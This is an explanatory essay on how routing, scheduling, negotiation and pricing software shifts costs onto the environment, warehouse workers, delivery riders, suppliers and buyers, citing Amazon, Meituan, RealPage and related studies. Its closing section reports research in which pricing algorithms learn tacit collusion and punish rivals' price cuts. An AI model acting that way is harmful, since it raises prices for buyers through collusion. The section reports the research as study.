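### What changes when fuel and carbon enter the objective

Delivery companies have planned routes by computer for decades. Most routing methods minimise one operator's financial cost, as *Evaluation of emissions reduction in urban pickup systems* (2023) notes. In the classic routing problem, the goal is only to minimise the total distance a fleet travels to visit every customer.

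Bektaş and Laporte (2011), in *The Pollution-Routing Problem*, widened that objective to include fuel, greenhouse gas emissions and travel time, each with its cost. The planner then has to choose speeds as well as routes. Demir (2012), in a doctoral thesis that develops the method, uses a fuel formula that comes down to this:

fuel = d × (A/v + B·M + C·v²)

Here d is the distance, v the speed, M the weight of the truck and its load, and A, B and C are constants that depend on the vehicle and the road. The first term is the fuel that keeps the engine turning, which falls with speed because the trip takes less time. The second is the fuel that moves the weight, which gives the planner a reason to deliver heavy orders early that a distance-only objective does not. The third is the fuel used to overcome air resistance, which grows with the square of the speed.

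The full objective adds the driver's wages to the cost of fuel and carbon. Demir uses £1.40 a litre for fuel and carbon together and about £7.90 an hour for the driver. For an empty truck on 100 km of flat road, the formula then gives these costs:

| Speed | Fuel | Fuel and carbon cost | Driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 km/h | 15.3 litres | £21.40 | £14.40 | £35.80 |
| 75 km/h | 16.4 litres | £22.90 | £10.60 | £33.50 |
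| 90 km/h | 18.2 litres | £25.50 | £8.80 | £34.30 |

The truck burns the least fuel at about 55 km/h, but its cheapest speed is about 75 km/h because slower trips cost more in driver wages. An agent that minimised time alone would drive at the 90 km/h limit. Compared with the cheapest speed, this would cost its owner less than £1 extra but increase fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions by 11%. In Demir's test cases with 100 customers, the planner chose the speed that balances fuel against wages on 82% to 93% of the road segments.

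Putting a price on carbon changes routes less than one might expect. In this example, doubling the price of fuel and carbon to £2.80 a litre would lower the cheapest speed only from 75 to 67 km/h and save about 4% of the fuel. A litre of diesel produces about 2.7 kg of carbon dioxide, so the extra £1.40 is equivalent to a carbon price of roughly £520 a tonne. Bektaş and Laporte similarly concluded from their experiments that minimising emissions is different from minimising cost, and that the cost of carbon dioxide seems to matter less than the cost of fuel or labour. A carbon price can still have larger effects on other choices, such as which truck to buy or whether to send the goods by rail.

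Planning for distance alone adds little to the total cost. Demir compared plans made for the shortest distance with plans made for the full objective in nine test cases, with between 10 and 200 customers in British cities. The total cost was 0% to 4% higher than with the full objective if the planner chose the best speeds after fixing the shortest routes, and 3% to 7% higher if it left the speeds alone. The algorithm only approximates the best plan, so the smallest differences may be noise. The totals also include wages, so the gap in emissions could be larger or smaller.

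The gap is small partly because total fuel use is distance multiplied by fuel burned per mile. *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* (2026), which models routing in six American cities, separates the effects of these two factors on emissions and concludes that cutting distance matters far more than keeping speeds up.

A time-only objective can do more harm, at least on fast roads. Demir compared six fuel models for an unloaded medium-sized truck and found that going from 50 to 100 km/h increased fuel use by 29% to 146%, depending on the model. The range is wide, so all these figures are uncertain. When he checked the models against measurements of three heavy trucks, the model behind the formula above overestimated fuel use by 15% to 42%. It is probably more reliable for comparing two plans than for predicting a fuel bill.

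### Why ships hurry and then wait

Ships are the clearest case of avoidable emissions. According to Maritime Professional, a study by University College London and the consultancy UMAS found that the types of ship it covered spend 15 to 22 days a year at anchor outside ports, waiting for a berth. Many could have burned much less fuel by sailing more slowly and arriving when the berth was free.

The saving can be large because a ship's fuel use per hour rises steeply with speed. A common simplification is that it rises with the cube of speed, so fuel use per mile rises with the square. Suppose a ship is sailing 5,400 nautical miles to a port with no free berth for 15 days. At 18 knots it arrives after 12.5 days and waits another 2.5. At 15 knots it arrives as a berth becomes free and, by this rule, burns 31% less fuel on the way. It also avoids running its auxiliary engines at anchor. In practice,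 fuel use also depends on the load, the hull and the weather, and most ships don't wait this long.

Rhodes, Leiphardt and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of a port queuing system on CO2 emissions from container shipping*, attribute ships' rush to port partly to how ports allocate berths. Many ports serve ships in order of arrival, so captains race for an earlier place in the queue. A ship that speeds up gains a place only by pushing another ship back. If all the ships speed up equally, the order stays the same and they all burn more fuel.

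Shipping contracts add to emissions, especially for tankers and for ships that carry bulk goods such as grain or ore. A customer often hires such a ship for a single voyage, under a contract that requires it to proceed with "utmost dispatch", meaning as fast as is reasonably possible. If the port then keeps the ship waiting longer than the contract allows, the customer pays the shipowner compensation called demurrage. The Global Maritime Forum (2023) explains that this rewards the owner for sailing fast and then waiting, whatever the conditions at the port. The owner may profit from the delay at the customer's expense, while everyone else bears the effects of the extra emissions.

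Better software does not solve this. The Forum points out that ships still arrive when no berth is free, even though satellite tracking and route optimisation already remove most of the uncertainty about arrival times. An agent planning voyages for a shipowner's profit under these contracts would have good reason to sail fast, and a more accurate forecast of the queue might only help it get there ahead of other ships. Changing one ship's objective would not help much either, since a ship that slowed down could lose its place in the queue and break its contract.

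A contract clause called virtual arrival is meant to fix the problem. The owner and the customer agree that the ship may slow down, and they treat it as having arrived when it would have at its original speed. Poulsen and Sampson (2019), in *'Swinging on the anchor'*, report that such agreements are uncommon. Rhodes and colleagues attribute this to conflicting commercial interests, the lack of a standard way to share the savings, and an industry habit of treating full speed as normal. Shipping Australia (2026) reports the consultancy Drewry's finding that container ships now wait longer for a berth than before the Covid pandemic. According to Drewry, terminal operators also aim mainly for a high return on capital rather than short waits for ships.

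Estimates of the savings from timed arrival vary with the type of ship and how early the crew learns when the berth will be free. *Lowering containership emissions through Just In Time arrivals* (2022), from the IMO, the United Nations' shipping regulator, estimates that container ships could save 14% of their fuel per voyage. The International Chamber of Shipping's *Containership data builds business case for JIT arrivals* explains that the 14% figure assumes a ship can adjust its speed over the whole voyage, and that a more limited form of the scheme would save about 6%. The UCL and UMAS study puts the potential cut in emissions at about 10% for container ships and dry bulk carriers, 16% for oil tankers and gas carriers, and almost 25% for chemical tankers. The Maritime Executive's *Just in time arrival could improve fuel efficiency 10-25 percent* (2024) describes these gains as comparable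 to those from fitting a ship with wind-assisted propulsion, but without the capital expense.

All of these estimates are calculations of what would happen if ships changed their behaviour. A change at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach is closer to a real test. In late 2021, with more than 100 ships anchored nearby, the two ports began giving each container ship its place in the queue when it left its previous port, rather than when it arrived. The system is voluntary. A ship's place depends on when it would arrive at a standard speed of 18 knots, so going faster no longer moves it up the queue. Ships that arrive early must also wait well out to sea, which keeps their exhaust away from people on the coast.

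Rhodes and colleagues used tracking data from 10,000 voyages between 2017 and 2023 to estimate that carbon dioxide emissions per voyage fell by 16% to 24% after the change. But emissions also fell moderately on voyages to comparison ports in Canada, Mexico and Washington State that had no such system. The researchers name higher fuel prices, changes in trade and new emissions rules as possible reasons, so the new queue probably caused less than the full reduction. The ports changed the rule that had made speed profitable, rather than asking shipping companies to care more about emissions, and did so within about a month of starting work on the problem.

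### When better routing lowers the external cost

Routing software can also reduce harm without anyone intending it to, since the shorter routes that save its owner fuel also cut exhaust. Fuller trucks help too, because fewer are needed. Bektaş and Laporte found that using fewer vehicles generally reduces fuel consumption, and fewer trucks on the road also means less delay for other traffic. The agents' own electricity use adds little to emissions. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Toward Sustainable AI Deployment*, estimate that generating a language model's answer to one supply-chain task emits between 0.02 and 17 grams of carbon dioxide. Burning about a teaspoon of diesel emits as much as the top figure.

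A ride-hailing company has more reason to reduce empty miles when it pays for them. In San Francisco, ride-hailing cars drove about 20% of their miles without a passenger. The drivers generally paid for that fuel, while the companies benefited from having a free car near every customer. A company that owned a driverless fleet would pay for the empty miles itself. *Economic and environmental benefits of automated electric vehicle ride-hailing services* (2024) simulated such a fleet in New York, with software that parked idle cars instead of letting them cruise and matched cars to customers centrally. Traffic volume fell by 10% and average speed rose by 4%. But these results come from a simulation of a well-run fleet. The simulations of shared rides that Erhardt and colleagues reviewed had also predicted large benefits, assuming that everyone would take part and one planner would control all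 the cars.

In slow traffic, saving time and saving fuel tend to go together. Demir's formula estimates that an empty truck burns about 24 litres per 100 km at 20 km/h and 15 at 55 km/h. An agent that routes a truck around a jam can therefore save its owner time and fuel while reducing delays for the drivers behind it. Above 55 km/h, driving faster uses more fuel per kilometre, so an agent that must deliver quickly will raise emissions.

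Distance is a poor guide to harm when some roads are much more sensitive than others. If a truck does 20 cents of harm per mile on a highway and $1 per mile on a street lined with homes, ten miles of highway do $2 of harm. A route two miles shorter, with five miles of highway and three of residential street, does $4. The carrier saves two miles of fuel and carbon emissions probably fall, but the people along the route are worse off. An agent can avoid this only if its objective or its map distinguishes the two kinds of road.

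People use more transport when it becomes cheaper. If software cuts the miles per delivery by 10%, total mileage still rises once the number of deliveries grows by more than about 11%. Ride-hailing can add traffic in a similar way. In the surveys that Erhardt and colleagues cite, between 43% and 61% of ride-hailing trips replaced public transport, walking or cycling, or would not have taken place at all, so those trips put more cars on the road however efficient their routes were.

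## Workers and suppliers: pace, schedules and price pressure

In Demir's truck example, including the driver's wages raised the cheapest speed from 55 to 75 km/h, because a faster trip takes fewer paid hours. Other employers make the same calculation. A warehouse that handles more packages per paid hour has a lower cost per package, and a food-delivery platform that delivers more meals per rider can promise faster service. Software that schedules work to cut cost or time will therefore tend to set a faster pace, which puts strain on workers.

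Unlike the residents beside the road, workers agreed to the job and earn wages for it. If a warehouse has to pay more to fill dangerous jobs, the higher wages compensate workers for some of the harm and add that part to the owner's costs. But this works only if applicants know how dangerous the job is and can easily go elsewhere. It works badly when software raises the pace after people have taken the job.

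Suppose a faster work rate saves a warehouse $400,000 a year and causes 20 more injuries a year. Each injury costs $40,000. The employer pays $15,000 of that through insurance and lost working time, and the worker, the worker's family and public health programmes bear the other $25,000. The employer gains $100,000 a year overall, while the others lose $500,000. That $500,000 is an external cost unless wages rose to make up for the extra risk.

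### Work rates in Amazon's warehouses

The most detailed evidence on warehouse pace comes from the US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP). Its majority staff, under Senator Bernie Sanders, investigated Amazon for 18 months. Their report, *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), draws on 135 interviews with workers and more than 1,400 documents, photographs and videos that workers supplied. Amazon supplied 285 documents. The workers came forward themselves, so their accounts are better evidence of how the system operates than of how common each experience is.

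Amazon's software measures pace in several ways, including a worker's "rate", the number of tasks completed per hour. Workers reported targets of up to 350 items an hour for putting stock away, 450 for picking items and 600, or one every six seconds, for sealing small packages with a machine. Another measure, "takt time", is the average number of seconds between scans. One worker had to keep it at 13 seconds or less, and pauses to stretch, use the toilet or deal with a broken machine counted towards the average. At that pace, a five-minute toilet break takes up the time allowed for 23 items.

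Amazon also tracks time when a worker is not doing a task. When workers fall behind, automated systems start disciplinary procedures that can end in dismissal. Workers who beat their targets told the committee they got no bonus for it.

These targets create the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom described, in which an employer rewards the duty it can measure and workers neglect the rest. Amazon measures speed to the second but has no similar measure of how carefully someone lifts a box. Workers said that to keep up they broke safety rules by skipping the ladder or lifting heavy items without help. Some targets also stay the same however hard the task is. One worker's card allowed 37 seconds to pack a box, whether it held one item or thirty.

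Some warehouses also post workers' speeds and rank them against each other. This has the same flaw as the first-come queue for ships. If everyone packs 5% faster, nobody moves up the ranking and everyone is more tired.

Amazon says that it has no "fixed quotas", which may be literally true because its targets vary with the building, the season and the number of packages. But in a 2020 letter to members of Congress, the company described "target performance expectations", and the variation does little to help a worker who can lose their job for missing a target.

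### The injury figures and Amazon's reply

US employers must record any work injury that needs more than first aid or leads to lost or restricted work. The committee used these records to compare Amazon with federal averages for warehouses with at least 1,000 workers, the comparison Amazon prefers.

| Recorded injuries per 100 full-time workers | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
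| Amazon warehouses | 9.01 | 6.59 | 7.64 | 6.97 | 6.54 |
| All large US warehouses | 5.8 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Even this comparison makes Amazon look safer than it is, because Amazon employs almost 80% of the people who work in warehouses of that size, so its own injuries largely determine the average. The average for US warehouses of every size was 4.8 in 2023, and Amazon's rate was 36% higher. (The committee puts the difference at 31%, which does not match its own two rates.) Amazon's rate was nearly double that of warehouses run by other companies in every year from 2017 to 2023.

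In its published reply, Amazon calls the Senate report's main premise "fundamentally flawed" and argues that if speed caused injuries, injuries would have risen as the company got faster. The company points to falling injury rates, according to TTNews' *Amazon Rejects Senate Report on Workplace Safety Standards*. The rate did fall by 27% between 2019 and 2023. The committee fairly objects that 2019 was an unusually bad year, but its own figures imply that the 2023 rate was still about 10% below the 2017 rate.

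A falling injury rate does not show that speed is harmless, though, because better equipment or training could have prevented more injuries than faster work caused. Deliveries can also get faster without anyone packing faster, if warehouses are closer to customers. Amazon's jobs may also involve more repetitive handling than the average warehouse job, so pace may not explain the whole gap the committee found between Amazon and other companies.

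Amazon's internal studies come closer to isolating the effect of pace. During the Covid pandemic, the company temporarily stopped disciplining workers who missed speed targets and gave them more time off. An internal team called Project Soteria found that both policies lowered the risk of injury and asked to make them permanent. Senior leaders refused, citing concern about productivity and on-time delivery. The pandemic changed much else in warehouses, so other changes may also have affected the risk of injury. But two years later the team again found a link between speed and injuries and proposed a slower pace, which Amazon also rejected. A second internal team suggested that workers' "frailty" explained the injuries, and Amazon told the committee that this analysis was the accurate one.

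After the first refusal, Amazon's leaders told Project Soteria to find ways to maximise work rates without increasing injuries. This instruction is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's rule of keeping every omitted attribute at its present level, but Amazon's injury rate was already high.

In 2021, another internal team, Project Elderwand, worked out how many times per shift a picker could repeat the same movements before the risk of back injury rose. It also designed a way to keep workers below that number. Amazon tested how the limit would affect customers and decided not to adopt it. The company had an estimate of the harm and a practical way to reduce it, so the obstacle was the effect on its service.

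Fines gave Amazon little reason to decide otherwise. The federal safety regulator, OSHA, could impose at most about $16,000 for a serious violation, and the penalties it proposed for more than 50 violations at Amazon over two years totaled less than $300,000. California fined the company nearly $6 million over quotas in June 2024, about twenty times that total. By the end of that year, four states had laws requiring warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas and the consequences of missing them.

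Disclosing quotas helps workers who don't know their targets, but workers can still get hurt trying to meet a target they know. The Warehouse Worker Protection Act, a federal bill that the committee endorsed, would also have banned quotas that kept workers from following safety rules or using the toilet, and required employers to leave time for safety when they set a rate.

### How riders' shortcuts became the standard

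A food-delivery platform has to estimate how long each trip should take and can learn this from earlier trips. In September 2020, the Chinese magazine Renwu reported on how this affected riders at the two largest platforms, Meituan and Ele.me. The investigation was based on six months of research, according to Chuang (2020), which published an English translation.

The average order in 2019 took ten minutes less to deliver than three years earlier, according to Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020). In *外賣騎手血汗生涯突顯市場失靈*, 黃 (2020), an accounting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, attributes the faster deliveries partly to the growing number of riders but more to machine learning, which gradually removed the slack from each delivery.

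Riders gained some of that time by breaking the law. Renwu spoke to a Shanghai rider who rode against traffic on almost every order and saved about five minutes each time. Another estimated that obeying traffic rules would halve the number of orders he could deliver in a day. Late deliveries brought bad reviews and lower pay, so riders had a strong reason to take these risks.

An invented example shows how shortcuts can reduce the time limit for every rider. Suppose a legal trip takes 30 minutes and a trip against the traffic takes 25. If half the riders take the shortcut and the platform sets its limit at the average trip time, the limit is 27.5 minutes and the law-abiding riders are 2.5 minutes late on every order. Once they switch as well, the average and the limit both fall to 25 minutes. A rider who wants any margin for a slow lift or a late kitchen must then also speed or run red lights.

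Riders can end up breaking the law without anyone at the platform wanting them to. The platform records how long each delivery took but not how the rider managed it, so an illegal trip looks like an efficient one. The software could also cause violations more directly. Beijing Review's *How can food delivery people's working conditions be improved?* (2020) describes routes that regularly sent riders against traffic, along footpaths and onto highways.

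The casualty figures are serious but do not measure how much of the danger came from the time limits. Renwu cites Shanghai police figures showing that a rider was hurt or killed every two and a half days on average in the first half of 2017. For the whole year, Sina Online counts 117 accidents in the city involving food or parcel delivery, with 9 deaths and 134 injuries. Neither figure is a rate per trip, and the number of riders was growing. Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had studied riders since 2017, told Renwu that shorter delivery times were certainly the most important reason for the rise in accidents. Pedestrians, who have no contract with the platform, also face some of this risk.

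Public anger led Meituan and Ele.me to ease their tight deadlines within days, as Caixin Global's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants' Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020) reported. Ele.me also announced a checkout button that would let customers offer to wait five or ten minutes longer, but the button set off a bigger controversy, according to 21世纪学生英文报's *Lightening the load* (2020). Ele.me was asking customers to correct, one order at a time, a limit that it had set itself. It could instead have calculated the shortest legal trip time and set no limit below it.

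### Europe's rules for platform work

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires platforms to tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them. For automated decisions, platforms must also disclose the main factors, how much each one counts and how a worker's behaviour affects the result. A rider could use this rule to find out whether the platform uses the speed of earlier trips to set time limits for later ones.

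The directive also allows only a human to suspend a worker or close an account. Workers can ask for an explanation of an automated decision and for a review, and the platform must answer a review request within two weeks. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, and the evaluators must have authority to overrule the software.

Article 12 limits pace by forbidding platforms from using automated systems in a way that puts "undue pressure" on platform workers or endangers their health. The article sets no numerical limit, so courts and regulators will have to decide what pressure is undue. A time limit that riders can meet only by riding against traffic would be hard to defend.

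This protection, set out in Article 12, covers only employees, while the rights to information and review cover everyone who works through a platform, including the self-employed. Platforms treat many of their workers as freelancers. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites European Commission estimates that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps and that platforms wrongly classify one in five of them as independent. The directive therefore presumes that someone is an employee if the platform controls the work, unless the company proves otherwise. The directive applies to digital labour platforms, so ordinary warehouses fall outside these rules even if they direct their employees with similar software.

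Rules about dismissal can affect safety as well. Drivers in about a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch they accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. In the group's survey of platform workers in Texas, which Simet and Bacciarelli also describe, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. The platforms later cleared nearly half of those workers of wrongdoing. A driver who can challenge a suspension has less reason to accept a dangerous trip. Without waiting for the directive, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems.

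Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the 2 December 2026 deadline for writing the directive into national law, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of it in place, and about ten other states had finished consultations or published work plans. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft law. The EU's Court of Justice can fine states for such delays. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, also reports that unions warn some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws.

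In Germany, some food delivery riders work for subcontractors rather than for the platform. The platform can still influence a rider's working day through what it pays the subcontractor and how fast it wants the food delivered, but the subcontractor is responsible for the rider's wages. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, has called for a rule requiring platforms to employ their workers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support such a rule in *Employees without Employers*.

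### How a buyer's terms reach a supplier's workers

Every firm that buys goods has some influence over its suppliers' workers. Suppose a factory has 100 workers who together make 100 units an hour and earn $3 an hour each. If a buyer orders 20,000 units, the factory needs 25 eight-hour days to make them and pays $60,000 in wages.

Now suppose the buyer wants the goods in 20 days at the same price, so the workers have to work ten hours a day. If overtime pays one and a half times the normal wage, the wage bill rises by $6,000 to $66,000. The factory can accept a lower profit, or it can keep the bill at $60,000 by paying overtime at the ordinary rate, which shifts the cost of faster delivery to the workers.

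A late change is worse. If the buyer changes the design after five days, making the finished units useless, but keeps the 20-day deadline, the factory has 15 days to make 20,000 units. This takes more than 13 hours a day. The supplier might hire another factory. It might also refuse or ask for more time, but a supplier that depends on one large customer may feel unable to do either.

Only some of these losses are external costs. If the factory pays full overtime and earns $6,000 less, the loss stays with a firm that accepted the terms. If wages fall generally because customers pay less, that is a price effect, since the buyers gain what the workers lose. The clearest external costs are uncompensated injuries and exhaustion from the longer days. Withheld overtime pay is mainly a transfer from workers to others, but it is still a concern and is illegal in many places.

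A procurement agent normally has data on the price and delivery date but not on the overtime needed to meet them. It also makes it cheaper for buyers to have suppliers compete, which could put small suppliers under pressure more often. But agents can also help suppliers. Some of Walmart's suppliers got earlier payment, which makes it easier to pay wages on time, and an agent that forecast demand well could place orders earlier and change them less.

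### When both sides bargain through agents

When suppliers use agents too, the price may depend on how the two agents bargain. Liang and Xu (2026) tested this in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, using nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations.

In the main experiment, a seller could make a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer could resell it for $60. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The two agents took turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for at most ten rounds, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. Each agent's prompt included the profit formulas, an instruction to reject any deal that lost money, and the rate at which each side's profit shrank with every extra round. The faster a side's profit shrank, the more it needed a quick deal.

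The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the greatest possible joint profit, before counting the cost of delay. Their split of the profit varied much more. The table gives the shares for each company's strongest model in the test, first against a copy of itself and then against the other companies' models.

| Model | Buyer's share against a copy of itself | Own share when buying from the others | Own share when selling to the others |
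|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 38% | 55% | 43% |
| Gemini-3-Pro (Google) | 54% | 67% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 91% | 60% | 27% |

For an order of 80 units when demand is high, the joint profit is about $2,160. The supplier receives about $47 a unit if the agents split that profit as two copies of GPT-5.2 did on average, but about $32, only $2 above its production cost, if they split it as two copies of Qwen3-Max did.

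All three models got a larger share as buyer than as seller when they faced a competitor's model. The buyer's private knowledge of demand may explain part of this. Within one company's range, the stronger model also did better. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 selling to the weaker GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 selling to GPT-5.2. But general capability did not predict bargaining success across companies, as Qwen3-Max was capable but sold poorly. A small supplier that picks its agent by general test scores could therefore lose money on every order without knowing why.

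Urgency mattered more than the choice of model. Buyers took an average of 71% of the profit when the seller was in more of a hurry, and 40% when the buyer was. A real supplier that needs cash to pay this month's wages would be in the weaker position. The buyers still took less from hurried sellers than the roughly 91% that economic theory predicts for a perfectly strategic buyer.

Even so, these averages predict individual deals poorly. Model strength, urgency, demand and who made the first offer together explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. The results for particular models will also date quickly, because newer versions have replaced the ones tested.

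Some weaker models agreed to deals that lost money, despite their instructions. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B did so as a seller in 10% of its negotiations. The strongest models never did so against copies of themselves, though Qwen3-Max was the seller in three loss-making deals out of 1,440 between different companies' models. A supplier can prevent this with a simple automatic check that the payment covers its costs. The check needs to count full overtime pay as a cost, or it will approve orders that are profitable only because the workers are underpaid.

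The experiment cannot show what happens to suppliers' workers, because they are not parties to the deal and the cost of making each unit in Liang and Xu's model stays at $30 however low the price falls. The agents negotiated only quantity and payment, so they could not shorten a deadline or change an order late. A direct link between AI negotiation and working conditions still needs evidence. Researchers could look for one by comparing hours, pay and injuries at suppliers before and after a large customer starts buying through an agent, and over the same period at similar suppliers whose customers still use human buyers.

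## Pricing systems: higher prices for buyers

Liang and Xu's agents bargained over every order, but most sellers post a fixed price. Many now use software that sets prices to maximize its owner's profit. In a competitive market this does buyers little harm, because a seller that charges too much loses customers to its rivals. Buyers are harmed when the software weakens that competition and sellers charge supracompetitive prices, meaning prices above the level that independent competition would produce.

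Pricing systems can raise prices for buyers when rival sellers use software from a vendor that pools their private data. Prices can also rise without any contact between sellers, if each seller's program learns from experience that cutting prices is unprofitable, or if each seller uses a language model that tends to keep prices high.

### How much of the buyers' loss is waste

When sellers raise their prices together, much of what buyers lose is a transfer to the sellers, and only the rest is a loss to society as a whole. The simulated market in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) is simple enough that both parts can be calculated. Four sellers offer similar products that each cost one unit to make, treated here as $1. If all four charge p dollars, the share of potential buyers who buy is 4x/(4x + 1), where x = e^((2 − p)/0.25).

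The competitive price in this market is $1.33. At that price, no seller can earn more by changing its own price alone. A monopolist that owned all four sellers would charge $2.05. For every 100 potential buyers, the two prices have these results:

| | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who buy | 98 | 76 | −22 |
| Buyers' gain from buying | $102.0 | $36.0 | −$66.0 |
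| Sellers' profit | $32.6 | $80.4 | +$47.8 |
| Total | $134.6 | $116.4 | −$18.2 |

The 76 people who still buy pay 72 cents more each, which moves about $55 from them to the sellers. The other 22 go without a product that was worth more to them than the $1 it costs to make. They lose about $11, and the sellers lose about $7 of profit on those sales. These two losses total about $18, which is the waste, and the transfer is the sellers' net gain of about $48 ($55 minus $7).

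How much of a price increase is a transfer and how much is waste depends on how easily buyers can go without. People need somewhere to live, so a rent increase is probably mostly a transfer from tenants to landlords. The waste comes from flats that stand empty and tenants who move further out or share a room. The transfer can still be a good reason to act, since tenants are often poorer than their landlords.

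### RealPage and the pooled rent data

RealPage is the largest American provider of software that recommends rents to landlords. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage's two main products used private data from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that promotes competition, adds that RealPage updated the data every night. The data included the rents tenants paid after discounts, which rivals could not learn from advertisements.

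A landlord who has ten empty flats and does not know how full the neighbouring buildings are has good reason to cut the rent before the neighbours do. If the landlord's software has data showing that the neighbours are nearly full and renewing leases at higher rents, it can recommend no cut. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) about Pinnacle, a large apartment manager that used RealPage, similarly argues that landlords are more likely to compete on price when they lack each other's private data.

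The department sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords in January 2025. It alleged that the landlords had unlawfully shared data through RealPage and agreed to align their prices by using its software as designed. The software had "guardrails", rules that overrode the ordinary model and tended to raise rents. RealPage also held meetings where competing landlords discussed pricing strategy. Fortune (2025) reports that landlords could decline the software's recommendations. But prosecutors alleged that RealPage made declining slow and difficult and encouraged landlords to accept recommendations automatically.

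It is less clear how much the software raised rents. Prosecutors cited a landlord who began increasing rents within a week of adopting it and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months, according to ProPublica. That figure covers only one landlord and isn't compared with other rents over the same months, so it can't show how much of the increase was due to the software. The software was widely used in some cities. North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used it to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas, WSOC-TV reports.

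RealPage's lawyer says its use of data has led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. Research by Calder-Wang and Kim, cited by the American Antitrust Institute, gives this some support. It found that in weak markets, rents fell sooner where many landlords used pricing software. But software could respond quickly to weak demand and still keep rents too high when demand is strong.

In November 2025, RealPage and the Justice Department agreed to a settlement under which the software may now price a flat using only the landlord's own private data and public information, with two exceptions. If a building has less than two years of records and the landlord has nothing comparable, the software may use data from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. It may also make limited use of market surveys from before 30 September 2024.

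RealPage may still train its models on rivals' private data, but the data must be at least 12 months old and must not come from an active lease. Its current models must not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and future models trained on private data must not distinguish areas within the country. Each landlord must be free to reject a recommendation and must set its own limits on price changes, which must be as loose for cuts as for increases. A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the department can extend the monitoring by up to 18 months. RealPage paid no penalty and admitted no wrongdoing.

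The Justice Department's *Response to Public Comments* (2026) answered eight comments and kept the original terms of its deal with RealPage. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the deal on 19 May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

The American Antitrust Institute, the settlement's most detailed critic, pointed out that a landlord can still collect figures on its rivals and enter them into the software. This gap looks fairly small, because RealPage is not allowed to pass those figures on to other landlords, and a landlord who gathers them may be breaking competition law anyway. The institute also found a definition that RealPage could read as allowing it to keep using live data from all its customers. The Justice Department has explained the definition the opposite way, which should make that reading hard to defend in court.

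The institute's objection about shared pricing rules is harder to answer. Suppose RealPage recommended a 20% increase to every landlord in a city without using any private data. Each landlord would know that its competitors had probably received similar advice, and could raise its own rent by 10% with little fear of losing tenants. Limits on data do not prevent this, and the right to reject a recommendation helps only if landlords want to reject it. The institute therefore asked the department to keep watching rents in the affected cities and to reopen the case if rents stay above the competitive level.

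Other cases have cost the industry more. Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026) reports that a court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in renters' litigation against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. Several states are still pursuing RealPage and reject its argument that the federal deal ended their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The settlement that the Justice Department proposed for Pinnacle in September 2026 is also stricter on training, and would bar Pinnacle from using outside software trained on any other landlord's data, however old.

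A procurement agent could face the same problem when buying freight. If ten carriers bid through agents from one vendor, and the vendor uses all their past bids to advise each of them, inviting ten bids may bring the shipper little more competition than inviting one.

### Programs that learn not to cut prices

Sellers that share neither data nor a vendor can still have a reason to keep prices high if they compete repeatedly. Suppose all four sellers in Lee's market charge the monopoly price, so each earns about $20 a period for every 100 potential buyers. A seller that cuts its price to $1.50 earns $34 in that period, while each rival's profit falls to $8. If everyone then charges the competitive price for two periods, each seller earns about $8 in each period. The seller that cut its price gains $14 at first and then loses $24, so a seller that expects this response will not cut its price.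 Economists call this tacit collusion because it works without any agreement.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple software would learn to behave this way. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of scores Q(s, a). Here s is the set of prices that the sellers charged last period, and a is a price the program could charge now. After each period it updates the score of the price it has just charged:

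new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × best score available next period)

The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the score, and δ sets how much future profit counts. The program usually charges the price with the highest score but sometimes tests one at random, and it does this less often over time.

Two such programs, with no information about demand and no way to communicate, settled on prices well above the competitive level. The researchers then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and over the next several periods both prices rose back to their earlier level. Lee notes that punishing a price cut and then returning to the high price is the characteristic pattern of tacit collusion. If the programs had simply failed to find a better price, there would be no reason to expect the punishment.

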